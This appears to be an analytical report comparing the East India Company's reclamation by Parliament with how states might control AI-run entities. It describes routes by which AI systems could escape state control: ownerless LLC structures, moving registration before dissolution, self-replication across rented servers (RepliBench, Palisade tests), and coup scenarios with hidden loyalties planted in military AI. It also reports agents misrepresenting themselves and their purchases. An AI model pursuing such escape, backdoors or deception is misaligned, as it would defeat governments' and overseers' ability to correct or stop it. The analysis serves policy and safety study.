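# Whether the conditions that let states reclaim powers from chartered companies would hold for AI-run entities

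## The East India Company, AI-run entities and the question

The East India Company was an English, later British, trading company that existed from 1600 to 1874 and governed large parts of India for about a century. It collected taxes, ran courts, minted coins and waged war with its own army. Historians call a trading company that governs in this way a company-state. Parliament first put its rule in India under supervision, then ended the Company's trade, and in 1858 transferred its territories to the Crown. Several writers have recently compared AI companies, or companies that AI systems might one day run, with the East India Company, mostly to warn about how private power grows. The Company's history also raises the questions of how a state takes such power back and whether it could do so again.

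### How a trading company came to govern

A charter was a grant by a ruler or legislature that created a company and listed its privileges, often for a fixed term. In 1600 Elizabeth I granted one to a group of London merchants, creating the East India Company. The charter made them a single legal person that could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It also gave them a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope, at first for fifteen years. The Company gained most of its governing powers later, a few at a time. Merchants wanted walls and guards to protect the goods they stored on foreign coasts, and later charters let the Company fortify its posts, try offenders and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers.

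In 1757 Company troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and the Company replaced him with a man of its choice. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. From then on the Company used taxes to pay soldiers, who took territory that yielded more taxes. According to an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the Company began to tax 10 million Bengalis in 1765, about twice the population of England. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had 20 million subjects and an army of 50,000 men. London could not manage all this day by day, because a voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months each way, so the Company's men in India made treaties and waged wars on their own judgement.

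The same article draws on the internal records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. It finds that after the conquest of Bengal, both directors in London and officials in India came to treat sovereignty as the Company's own right, where earlier they had treated it as delegated by the Crown. On this account, Parliament acted against that claim as well as against misrule. The minutes are good evidence of what the directors believed but weaker evidence of what moved Parliament, which had plenty of other reasons to act.

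The main steps, up and then down:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1600 | Elizabeth I charters the Company and gives it a monopoly of English trade with the East Indies. |
| 1757 | Company troops win the Battle of Plassey and with it effective control of Bengal. |
| 1765 | The Mughal emperor grants the Company the diwani of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. |
| 1773 | Parliament's Regulating Act sets up a governor-general and a Crown court in Calcutta, and obliges the directors to show ministers their correspondence on Indian government. |
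| 1784 | The India Act puts the Company's government of India under a board of ministers. |
| 1813 | A charter act opens trade with India to other British merchants; the Company keeps its monopolies of tea and of trade with China. |
| 1833 | A charter act ends the Company's trade altogether and leaves it as the administrator of its territories. |
| 1858 | After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Government of India Act transfers the Company's territories and powers to the Crown. |
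| 1874 | What remains of the Company, by then little more than an office for paying dividends, ceases to exist. |

Reclaiming here means that a state uses law, purchase or force to take back or take over governing or economic power held by a company. Reclaiming the East India Company's powers took 85 years, from the first serious statute to the final transfer. Parliament took over supervision first, then trade, then territory.

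### Three kinds of AI-run entity

An AI-run entity is any organisation, whatever its legal form, in which AI systems make most of the decisions. Who or what is responsible for those decisions matters because it determines whom a state can summon, fine or buy out.

The simplest kind is the human-owned AI-run firm, a registered firm that people own and AI systems manage. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a working example.

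An ownerless entity is a registered entity with no human owner or controller. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has introduced a bill that would create such entities, called "non-human corporations". The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes them as full legal persons that could have human shareholders but would not need them.

An unregistered system is an AI system that holds money or acts in the world without any legal form. One example would be a program that runs on rented computers and pays the rent from a cryptocurrency wallet to which no person has the key. No public register lists it. A court that wanted a defendant would have to look for whoever started the program, and that person might be dead or impossible to find.

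The companies that develop AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, belong to none of these kinds as long as people make their decisions. The distinction matters because much of the writing that invokes the East India Company is about those companies.

### What AI systems have done with a business so far

The best-known trials have put AI agents (language models connected to software that lets them send messages, search the web and place orders over many steps) in charge of small businesses that people own. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, working with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems. The shop lost money. Employees persuaded the agent to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point its messages described it as a human in a blue blazer.

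In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models and better tools, including a customer database, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and links for collecting payment before an order went out. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business spread to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The executive agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason for caution about proposals to have one AI system supervise another.

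People also had to step in repeatedly. The two agents were ready to agree a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee was now the chief executive, based on an unsupported story about a vote. It could not spend money alone, because Anthropic had withheld the means of payment so that a human would check each purchase.

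Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease for Andon Market at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff. After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to a New York Times report cited in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for those months comes to $30,000, about half the loss if it is included. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop.

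The shop's first dismissal shows fairly precisely how much the AI manager, Luna, decides. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A government with a complaint about Andon Market would be dealing with Andon Labs, an ordinary startup that has two founders and a lease and is the legal employer of everyone who works in the shop.

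Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a café lease in Stockholm, a budget and full operational authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, is more upbeat. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection and that he doubted humans could do much better than the agent with the vending machine. He also guessed that AI would be able to run something like Walmart in about two years. These are a founder's statements about his own product, and a test with some 25 Fortune journalists went less smoothly. The agent lost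 track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything the night before the event. It did reject a forged letter of authority, and it refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. But the journalist was a customer, and an operator would presumably not want its shop to close whenever a customer asks, so the refusal is little guide to how an agent would respond to its owner or to a court.

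A trial that did not involve Andon Labs did no better. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run in which an agent built on an OpenAI model had a computer, $350 and a live phone app with 61 users. It finished with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue, though a day is very little time to grow a business. The experimenters put the loss at $447, so they presumably count costs beyond the agent's own spending.

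All of this evidence is small-scale, and most of it comes from the people who ran the trials. The losses are also a poor guide to how later systems will perform, because the office shop went from losing money to mostly making it within about six months. The role people played seems more informative. They held the leases and employment contracts, and they could read what the agents wrote. Their ability to monitor the agents this way came under strain early. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its staff could still check almost every customer conversation by hand but could not keep up with the agents' other output, so it had set other AI agents to watch for clear misbehaviour.

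### Who draws the comparison, and where it is weak

None of these shops resembles a company-state, and the people who invoke the Company have larger organisations in mind. Allison Stanger, a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compares the Company's gradual colonisation of India with the speed at which DOGE, the cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration, worked its way into American public life. According to the centre's summary of her article, she expects technology firms to gain power by controlling information systems, critical infrastructure and cryptocurrency, and warns of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper, compares the Company's move from trading to governing with the position of AI laboratories whose models poorer countries cannot audit, copy or refuse. It argues that these countries' reliance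 on the technology gives the laboratories power to set norms. It proposes fairer access to computing power, mandatory transparency about how models behave, and a guaranteed ability to switch suppliers. The historian William Dalrymple, who has written a history of the Company, took up the comparison in a New York Times essay in August 2026.

Stanger and *The Invisible Charter* discuss firms run by people, while Yuval Noah Harari comes closer to discussing AI-run entities. He has used the Dutch East India Company as a parallel, and in a Financial Times article on the Argentine bill, summarised by Trowers & Hamlins, he points out that a human chief executive fears both bankruptcy and prison, whereas an AI could at most fear bankruptcy. This point concerns how states control companies, so it bears directly on whether they can reclaim powers from them. It also suggests that a warning about human-run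 laboratories may not apply to ownerless entities, or vice versa.

The comparison is weakest on who got the power back. The Company ruled a distant population, and Britain gained from that rule. The 1858 act vested the Company's territories in Queen Victoria, and a minister in London took over the directors' powers. Indians did not recover the governments they had lost to the Company, and British rule lasted until 1947. An AI-run entity might instead hold power over the citizens of the state trying to reclaim that power. That could help the state, because its citizens can vote, unlike the Company's subjects. It could also make reclaiming power harder if those citizens depended on the entity for courts or policing. British towns did not depend on the Company for these while Parliament argued about it for decades. The case is therefore evidence about whether a state can defeat a company, but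 it is very little evidence about whether the people under that company end up freer.

### The question

Which conditions let Britain take back the Company's powers, and which of those conditions held only because the Company was slow, in debt, staffed by people, and located in one place within Britain's reach?

The conditions that may have let the state reclaim the Company's powers are the state's superior force, the Company's need for credit (it ran short of cash in 1772 and turned to the government), scandal, officers whom the state could punish, a legislature that the Company never wholly captured, and time. Several of these clearly depended on physical facts. The Company's lands were half a world away, but its directors met three times a week in London, where ministers and courts could reach them. Most of its officers in India hoped to return to Britain. It is harder to say whether slow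 travel favored the state. The five-month voyage protected the Company by keeping ministers from stopping a war that a governor in Bengal had already begun, but it also kept the Company from rearranging itself overseas in the time Parliament took to pass an act.

An AI-run entity could differ on all of these points. It might act within seconds, fund itself from its own earnings, operate in several countries at once and have no officers. Andon Market has none of these advantages, but an unregistered system might have most of them, so each condition has to be assessed separately for each kind of entity.

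## Whether an AI-run entity would hold its powers by grant

A state's claim to a company's powers is simplest when the state granted them. Britain could make that claim about the East India Company's monopoly, which came from the Crown. It was harder to make about the Company's powers in Bengal, which the Crown had not granted. AI-run entities raise the same difficulty, because a government would have granted only some of their powers.

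### Three sources of the Company's power

The Crown granted the Company more powers over time. Later charters let it raise its own forces (1661), rule Bombay, which Charles II had received in a Portuguese dowry (1669), and mint money (1677). In India, though, the Company traded under licence from the Mughal emperors, and the diwani of 1765 was a Mughal grant too. By then the Company's army had conquered Bengal. The directors told their men to take Mughal agreements in the Company's name rather than England's, so that the English government would have less claim over what the Company did in Asia.

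The directors' account of where their power came from changed after the conquest of Bengal, according to Srivastava's (2022) study of the Company's minutes, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. Srivastava counted how often the Company's sovereignty was on the directors' agenda from 1750 to 1775. Few people then used the word "sovereignty" in a settled sense, so the count includes discussions of the Company's "rights". The subject came up around peace negotiations (with the French in 1753 and 1765, and with the Dutch company in 1761), again after the diwani, and most often in 1773, when Parliament was writing its first serious statute on the Company. Srivastava argues that making peace forced the directors to state what they held and on whose authority, and that they came to see the authority as their own. Their petitions show the change. In 1698 they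 defended the Company's "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival, but when they petitioned against the government's plans in the 1770s, they wrote only of rights, which are harder for a ruler to withdraw than privileges.

The change was probably less sharp than this suggests. In 1783 the directors were again petitioning about "rights and privileges". As early as the 1680s, they had held that English sovereignty stopped at England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed. Bengal gave them the revenue and the army to act on a claim they had made on and off for eighty years. An English court had foreseen the problem in a case argued in 1683–84. It upheld the Company's monopoly against an unlicensed trader because the king controlled foreign trade, but added that long possession of the trade would "in time give a right".

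Lord Chatham argued in 1767 that Bengal legally belonged to the Crown. A parliamentary committee then faced the objection that the Mughal emperor, not the king, had granted the diwani. The government and the Company left the question of ownership undecided and agreed that the Company would pay £400,000 a year. Within a few years the Company could not pay, and the Commons returned to the question. In 1773 it passed, by a wide margin, John Burgoyne's motion that all territory acquired by subjects belonged to the Crown. A further resolution claimed the Company's lands, treaty commitments and "military and civil powers" for the state. These resolutions did not have the force of statute, and Lord North, the prime minister, chose not to press the claim in the Regulating Act. Parliament put it into law only in the charter act of 1813, which left the Company in charge of its territories for another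 twenty years but declared the Crown sovereign over them.

Under Burgoyne's principle, Bengal belonged to the state because Clive and his officers were British subjects, whoever had granted it to them. A legislature could try the same approach with AI, for instance by declaring that anything an AI system acquires without a human owner belongs to the state. But the principle depends on the acquirer being a subject, as Clive was wherever he went. A program running on rented computers in four countries is not a subject of any state, and all four governments could claim the same cryptocurrency wallet on equally good grounds.

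### How an AI system could get control of a company

AI systems are not legal persons today. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, writes that legal recognition remains "in the gift of the state". He thinks most states could grant it to AI systems but that all of them should refrain for now, partly because people could use such legal persons to avoid liability. But an AI system might not need legal recognition if it could control something that is already a legal person.

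The law professor Shawn Bayern has worked out how. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, an American business form whose owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves in a contract called an operating agreement. The version that Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, first proposed goes roughly like this:

1. A person registers an LLC and is its only member.
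2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a named program determines.
3. The person transfers the program, and some money, to the LLC.
4. The person withdraws. The LLC can still own property and sign contracts, and no human member remains to change its rules.

Courts routinely enforce contracts that make an outcome depend on an outside fact, such as a market price. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that the state of a program can be such a fact. If so, an agreement can give legal effect to whatever the program computes.

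The main objection concerns step four. The uniform LLC act, a model that many American states have adopted, requires a company to wind up after 90 days without members, and New York's statute allows 180. The lawyer Matthew Scherer concluded that an LLC with no members could therefore exist only briefly. Bayern answers that the 90-day rule is a default, which the operating agreement can change. He also proposes avoiding the rule by having the founder set up two LLCs with identical agreements, make each the sole member of the other, and leave both. Each company then has a member, so the rule never applies. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, finds Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable but accepts that the pair of companies would work.

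A judge might still refuse to allow the method. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects the idea that courts would block it out of fear of robots or because the law exists to promote human rights. In a post on Oxford's law blogs, Bayern (2019) asks what separates an LLC with no members from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. The comparison fairly shows how little a formal power can be worth, but a court can summon thousands of members and order them to agree, which it cannot do when a company has no members.

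The method suits LLCs better than ordinary corporations. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* points out that American law requires a corporation's managers to be human. The article proposes keeping that rule and allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations.

### Competition among registries

LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity when a program makes its decisions without any human taking part. Those that no person owns are what this report calls ownerless entities. To find out whether they could exist outside the United States, LoPucki examined the company law of eight jurisdictions: Britain, Germany, Switzerland, China, India, Japan, the Cayman Islands and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders but let one company own another, and only Britain and Switzerland clearly banned two companies from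 owning each other. Britain required one human director, and five others required a human representative of some kind. That person seemed to have much independent authority only in Switzerland and China. Elsewhere the program could hire someone to file the papers and replace anyone who disobeyed.

Bayern thinks legislatures that dislike algorithmic control can easily amend their LLC statutes, but LoPucki thinks the market in registrations prevents this. A company can register almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and remain under the company law of the place where it registered. Governments earn money from registrations, and fees and taxes on companies supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. If a state banned algorithmic control, it would lose this business because founders who wanted such control would register elsewhere.

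Whoever set up such an entity might not even have to identify themselves. LoPucki recounts an experiment by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, who emailed 54 firms that set up companies for clients and asked each to form one without certified proof of his identity. Seventeen agreed. Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation and an account at one of the five largest American banks. For the account, he supplied a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. The experiment took place before 2011, and banks may have become stricter since.

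Events since 2018 support both sides. LoPucki cited an estimate that an American bill requiring companies to name their real owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed a version of it in 2021, so reform was possible. But the US Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*), and those are the companies that worried LoPucki most. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. These laws probably would not stop Bayern's method, since the LLC is the legal person and the program only makes its decisions.

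LoPucki seems right that one state acting alone can't keep ownerless entities from existing, but too quick to conclude that nobody can regulate them. As LoPucki acknowledges, a government can seize property within its territory whoever owns it. It can also set conditions for doing business there.

### Company forms designed for AI

Arbel and colleagues would rather give AI systems a company form of their own. They argue that AI systems copy themselves, split and merge, so after an accident nobody may be able to tell which system acted or for whom. To solve this, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI systems would run and humans would own. The owners would have to disclose themselves when they formed it, and a transfer of ownership would take effect only once it was on a public record.

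An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that proves it acts for the A-corp. It could use the key to issue narrower permissions to other systems, such as letting one copy spend up to $100 and another read settings but not change them. Banks and suppliers would check the permission without needing to know which copy they were dealing with. Anything a system did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's act, so the company could not avoid responsibility by saying that a copy had exceeded its orders. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake.

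Arbel and colleagues also expect the form to discipline the AI managers. An AI system needs money, energy and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own them. A manager would therefore be careful about which systems it gave permissions to, and A-corps with careless managers would go broke. This is a prediction about how a market would settle, and no A-corps exist yet to test it on.

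An A-corp would hold its legal powers entirely by grant. The AI systems inside it could own things and sign contracts only through an entity that a state had registered, and the state could presumably have the registry stop recognising the entity's key. The state could control AI systems this way only if they had to use A-corps. An AI system that can already pay its bills without one has little reason to accept disclosed owners and a public record. Arbel and colleagues accept that governments may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for anyone who deploys a capable AI agent.

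Argentina's bill would not require human shareholders. Nor do the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey, which all let other companies hold the shares. On shareholding, the bill would go further than they do only if it allowed a corporation with no shareholders. If the enacted law required a human administrator or local representative, an Argentine non-human corporation would be much like a German or Indian company that hires someone to be named in its filings. A law that required no people would openly allow what Bayern's pair of LLCs achieves through a workaround. Either way, the corporation would exist by Argentina's grant, and on the usual rule only Argentina could dissolve it. Chesterman expects that other states would probably recognise an AI person that one state had created, so one permissive country's law could have effects well beyond its borders.

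### Dissolution as an off-switch

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that governments may already have all the control they need over companies, because the power to dissolve them is an off-switch that is "already in place". Most of the paper is about suspending AI systems that hold rights of their own, and it sets companies aside as the easy case. Humans are born with rights that no state can revoke, whereas a corporation exists only because a state registered it, and the state can dissolve it at its discretion.

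In Delaware, where most large American companies register, the legislature has much more discretion to take back a company's powers than the attorney general does. The attorney general has to go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, and show that a corporation has abused, misused or failed to use its powers. A similar rule covers LLCs. Believing that a company has grown too powerful is not enough. A corporation also loses its charter if it leaves its franchise tax unpaid for a year, but a competent AI manager would presumably pay. The legislature has reserved the right to amend or repeal the corporation statute whenever it likes. American states began to reserve such powers after 1819, when the Supreme Court held in the Dartmouth College case that a charter was a contract a state could not simply rewrite. Alexander and Simon themselves cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel,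 who adds that dissolving a corporation takes "an appropriate process", which in Delaware means a lawsuit or a new law.

Their argument holds up well on rights, since a company has no right to exist that could stop a legislature willing to change the law. It is weaker on control, because dissolving the company leaves the AI system running. If Delaware dissolved an AI-run firm owned by humans, the owners would receive whatever was left after creditors were paid, and they could set up a new firm with the same software the next day. An ownerless entity could make its own preparations for dissolution. LoPucki notes that a capable program could keep encrypted copies in several countries, and declines to predict whether governments trying to track down such programs would succeed.

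The company could also move its registration elsewhere first. LoPucki lists four ways to do this, none of which requires moving property or staff. The company can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere, merge into one, or convert into a foreign company if both places allow it. Delaware and Nevada also let a company from outside the United States register with them while it continues to exist under its original law, so dissolving the American half would presumably leave the other half in existence. Courts in one American state can't dissolve a company that another state created. An entity could therefore do all its business in one government's territory while another government held the power to dissolve it.

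Some of an AI-run entity's power would survive even a perfectly executed dissolution, because that power never came from registration. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the East India Company, told the directors in 1783 that he had for a time lost all his formal authority, but that people's continued belief in some invisible backing had served him almost as well. An AI system that a country's doctors consulted every day would be in a similar position. As long as a copy was running somewhere and the doctors kept using it, striking its company off the register would do little to reduce its influence.

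Alexander and Simon could reasonably reply that nearly every kind of wealth depends on legal recognition. The law treats a program as property, as LoPucki points out, and a program can't own anything or bind anyone to a contract. Land registries, banks and patent offices deal only with persons. When a British company is dissolved, its remaining property passes to the Crown, so an ownerless entity in Britain could lose its buildings, patents and bank balance in one step. If Arbel and colleagues are right that AI systems need money and computing power for almost everything, losing these assets could stop an entity without anyone having to find its copies.

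This reply works best against a business with premises and staff in the country that registered it. It is much weaker against one that has put its assets into a foreign company, or with a person willing to hold them in their own name. A system that never registered would have no registration to lose. Bayern's 2014 essay began from the observation that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, without a bank or any legal person behind it. An unregistered system would have to rely on cryptocurrency and on whatever people or companies agreed to hold for it, which would limit it for as long as landlords, banks and suppliers insist on having a legal person to sue.

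## The state's superior force

Britain took back the Company's powers without fighting the Company's army, and ministers in London never had to plan a campaign against it, although it was at times larger than Britain's. Clive put the Company's army at 50,000 men in 1769, which was probably about the size of Britain's whole peacetime army. Estimates for the first years of the nineteenth century range from roughly 150,000 to 260,000. ProMarket puts the Company's military force above England's by 1800, but that depends on what one counts, because Britain was then at war with France and had a militia and more than 100,000 sailors besides its regular troops.

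### Why the Company's army was no threat to Britain

The main reason was that the Company's leadership and much of its property were in Britain. The directors worked in Leadenhall Street, a couple of miles from Parliament, and most of the shareholders lived in Britain. The warehouses and the auctions where the Company sold its tea were in London, and its ships returned to the Thames. A government with the law on its side could have stopped the Company's business with a court order and a few constables.

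The Company also relied on the Crown's forces to win its wars. A Royal Navy squadron carried Clive's troops to Bengal in late 1756 and helped them retake Calcutta in January 1757, and part of a Crown regiment fought at Plassey that June. Later the Crown stationed whole regiments in India at the Company's expense. When the directors refused to pay for four more in 1788, William Pitt's government passed an act that made the Company pay. Even the Company's power to court-martial its European soldiers came from a 1754 statute.

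Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, but their officers were British subjects with families in Britain, and most hoped to retire there. An officer who marched against the Crown would have given that up. The army also could not have reached Britain, because it would have met the Royal Navy after five months at sea in armed merchantmen.

Inside India, the Company's army did limit what London could do. In the mid-1790s ministers wanted to merge it with the Crown's forces, but they dropped the plan and improved the terms for the Company's officers because those in Bengal came close to mutiny. But these officers wanted rank and pay and did not dispute who ruled.

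Britain's superior force over the Company depended on being able to use it where the Company's decision-makers lived. Britain lacked that advantage in the American colonies, where it went to war in 1775, two years after the Regulating Act. The colonists' leaders, farms and militias were all across an ocean, and Britain lost. French help contributed a lot to the defeat, as did Britain's inability to simply send constables to arrest the Continental Congress.

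### What corresponds to London

If an AI-run firm has human owners, a state may be able to control it through them, much as Britain could control the East India Company through its directors in London. If the owners live in the state that wants to restrain the firm, the state can threaten them with fines or prison and may not need to act against the firm's computers at all. Governments already deal with AI developers this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts how the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had executives and an address, so the department could simply send it the order.

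If an entity has no owner or a system is unregistered, the state has nobody to send such an order to. The nearest equivalent to the entity's directors is the computers that run its model. How good a target those computers make depends on how many the entity needs and where they are. Two cases with round, illustrative numbers give a sense of the range.

Suppose first that an entity needs a data centre drawing 300 megawatts, about what a million British homes use on average. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would hold 200,000 chips. It would also have a substation, a cooling plant and a staff of technicians, so the entity could neither hide the site nor move it.

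A state can seize all of this if it is on the state's territory. The grid operator could cut the power within minutes of an order, though backup generators might run for another day or two on stored fuel unless someone switched them off. Police could secure the buildings in hours. Getting a minister or a judge to sign the order might well take longer than either. The state would need help from the power company and from someone on site who knew what to disconnect, and it could punish both for refusing. People who control their own machines can act even faster. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents were acting against outsiders from its research systems and contained them within about an hour.

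If the data centre is abroad, the government that hosts it has the force to close it. Another state that wants it closed has to persuade that government, which may be collecting taxes from it or using its services.

Seizing the site would also not necessarily destroy the entity. Most of those 300 megawatts are needed only to operate at scale. One copy of a large model can run on a single server with perhaps eight chips, and the site holds 25,000 such servers. If the entity has a copy of its weights (the stored numbers that make up the model) somewhere else, it loses nearly all its capacity but still exists. It would probably collapse as a business if it served millions of customers, but it might carry on if it had few customers and some money in a cryptocurrency wallet.

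The second case is an entity that runs on four rented servers in four countries. With eight chips each, the servers would draw about 50 kilowatts in total, too little for any grid operator to notice. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $700,000 a year, and running a smaller model would cost much less.

Each government can seize only the servers on its own territory. If the hosting company helps, this takes minutes, because the company only has to close an account and keep the disk. Finding the right account takes longer. Unless the law required it to find out more, a host might know only that a customer pays on time and uses a lot of computing power. When one government formally asks another for evidence, the answer commonly takes months.

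The four governments would also have to act at nearly the same time, because any surviving copy could rent replacements for the others. If each government has an independent 90% chance of acting in time, the chance that all four do is about 66%. With ten countries, it falls to 35%. A shared investigation would make the governments' chances less independent and could greatly raise the chance that they all act in time, but that chance would be close to zero if one government refused to take part.

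Police forces have carried out joint operations like this against ordinary criminals. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that its operators rented out to other criminals. Emotet was back by November. The operation was worth doing because it gave victims most of a year's relief, but seizing the servers did not remove the ability to rebuild the network.

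Governments have even less control over model weights that a developer has published, because anyone may already have a copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside estimates that published models trail the best private ones by only four to eight months, and notes that users can cheaply remove the refusals trained into a published model. An entity built on such a model could lose every server and still be restarted from a downloaded copy if some person or program remained to do it.

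### Whether AI systems could spread by themselves

A person could set up the four-server entity today by renting the machines and installing the software. It is less clear whether an AI system could do this without help. If it could, it would be able to replace servers faster than governments seized them.

The UK AI Security Institute tests the relevant skills with RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, copying the model onto new machines and staying there. The institute reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of its 20 evaluations, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access.

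These tasks are simplified versions of what a system would face outside the laboratory, where it would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to manage that, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted. In the original RepliBench tests, the institute also found that models struggled with the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers. States have some control over this obstacle because they decide how strict the checks must be.

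The published trend stops in 2025, and newer experiments go further. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a 2026 test by the security lab Palisade Research in which an agent left working copies of a model in four countries. However, the target machines had weak defences, and the researchers had told the agent which ones to attack. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue from simplified tests at Anthropic that small models may be months away from spreading, perhaps slowly, across cheap devices with no central point to shut off.

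The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that loss of control would require an AI system to combine several capabilities over a long period in the real world, and that current systems could not do so. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. The term describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. They cover only models available up to mid-2025, and they warn that responsible researchers may be unable to run realistic enough tests of the most dangerous abilities.

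The 2026 experiments are better evidence against complacency than evidence that the danger has arrived. In both, systems completed steps that earlier models failed, but neither experiment showed a system keeping itself running for months while people tried to remove it. An AI-run entity would have to do this to outlast a government.

### Technical options of last resort

If an AI system had spread too widely for police to seize it one machine at a time, a government might consider more drastic steps. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, assesses three that a government could in principle take alone and at short notice. The first is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area. The others are to shut down the internet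 worldwide and to deploy a specialised AI system against the rogue one.

None of the three was reliable, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All were highly uncertain and could have catastrophic side effects, possibly including nuclear retaliation. The internet's distributed design also makes a complete shutdown nearly impossible without devastating economic damage.

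Vermeer was considering an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. No government would use these measures against an entity that had merely ignored a court order. A pulse or a shutdown would also destroy much of what the government wanted to reclaim, along with a great deal that had never belonged to the entity. For most disputes, the realistic tools remain warrants, power switches and requests to other governments.

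A government also has to know whom it is dealing with, as Parliament always did with the Company. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack so that they could shape the international response.

### Whether a firm could match or subvert a state's forces

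A warrant or a power switch works only if soldiers, police and engineers obey the government. Even dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed a single leader, that leader would no longer need anyone's consent. The Company's army had this kind of check because its officers had their own reasons not to fight Britain, such as hoping to retire there. An army of machines loyal to a chief executive would lack that check.

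Forethought, a research organisation, describes several ways a company's leaders might use AI against the state. Suppose one company automates AI research before its rivals do, so its models improve much faster than theirs, and a few executives keep the best ones to themselves. The executives could set millions of copies to work designing weapons, with no human staff who might alert the authorities. Or they could take control of the state's existing weapons, by hacking its drones and robots or by hiding a loyalty to themselves in the AI systems the military buys. Each generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next without anyone else at the company knowing. The executives might not have to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

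The blog Planned Obsolescence reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that armies may come to depend on AI for defence. Software developers already depend on it in this way, because they need it to find and fix security flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. If one company pulled far enough ahead, armies might have no adequate defence against its AI except that same AI. The company could then sell armies AI systems that obeyed the company, or refuse to sell and build its own weapons.

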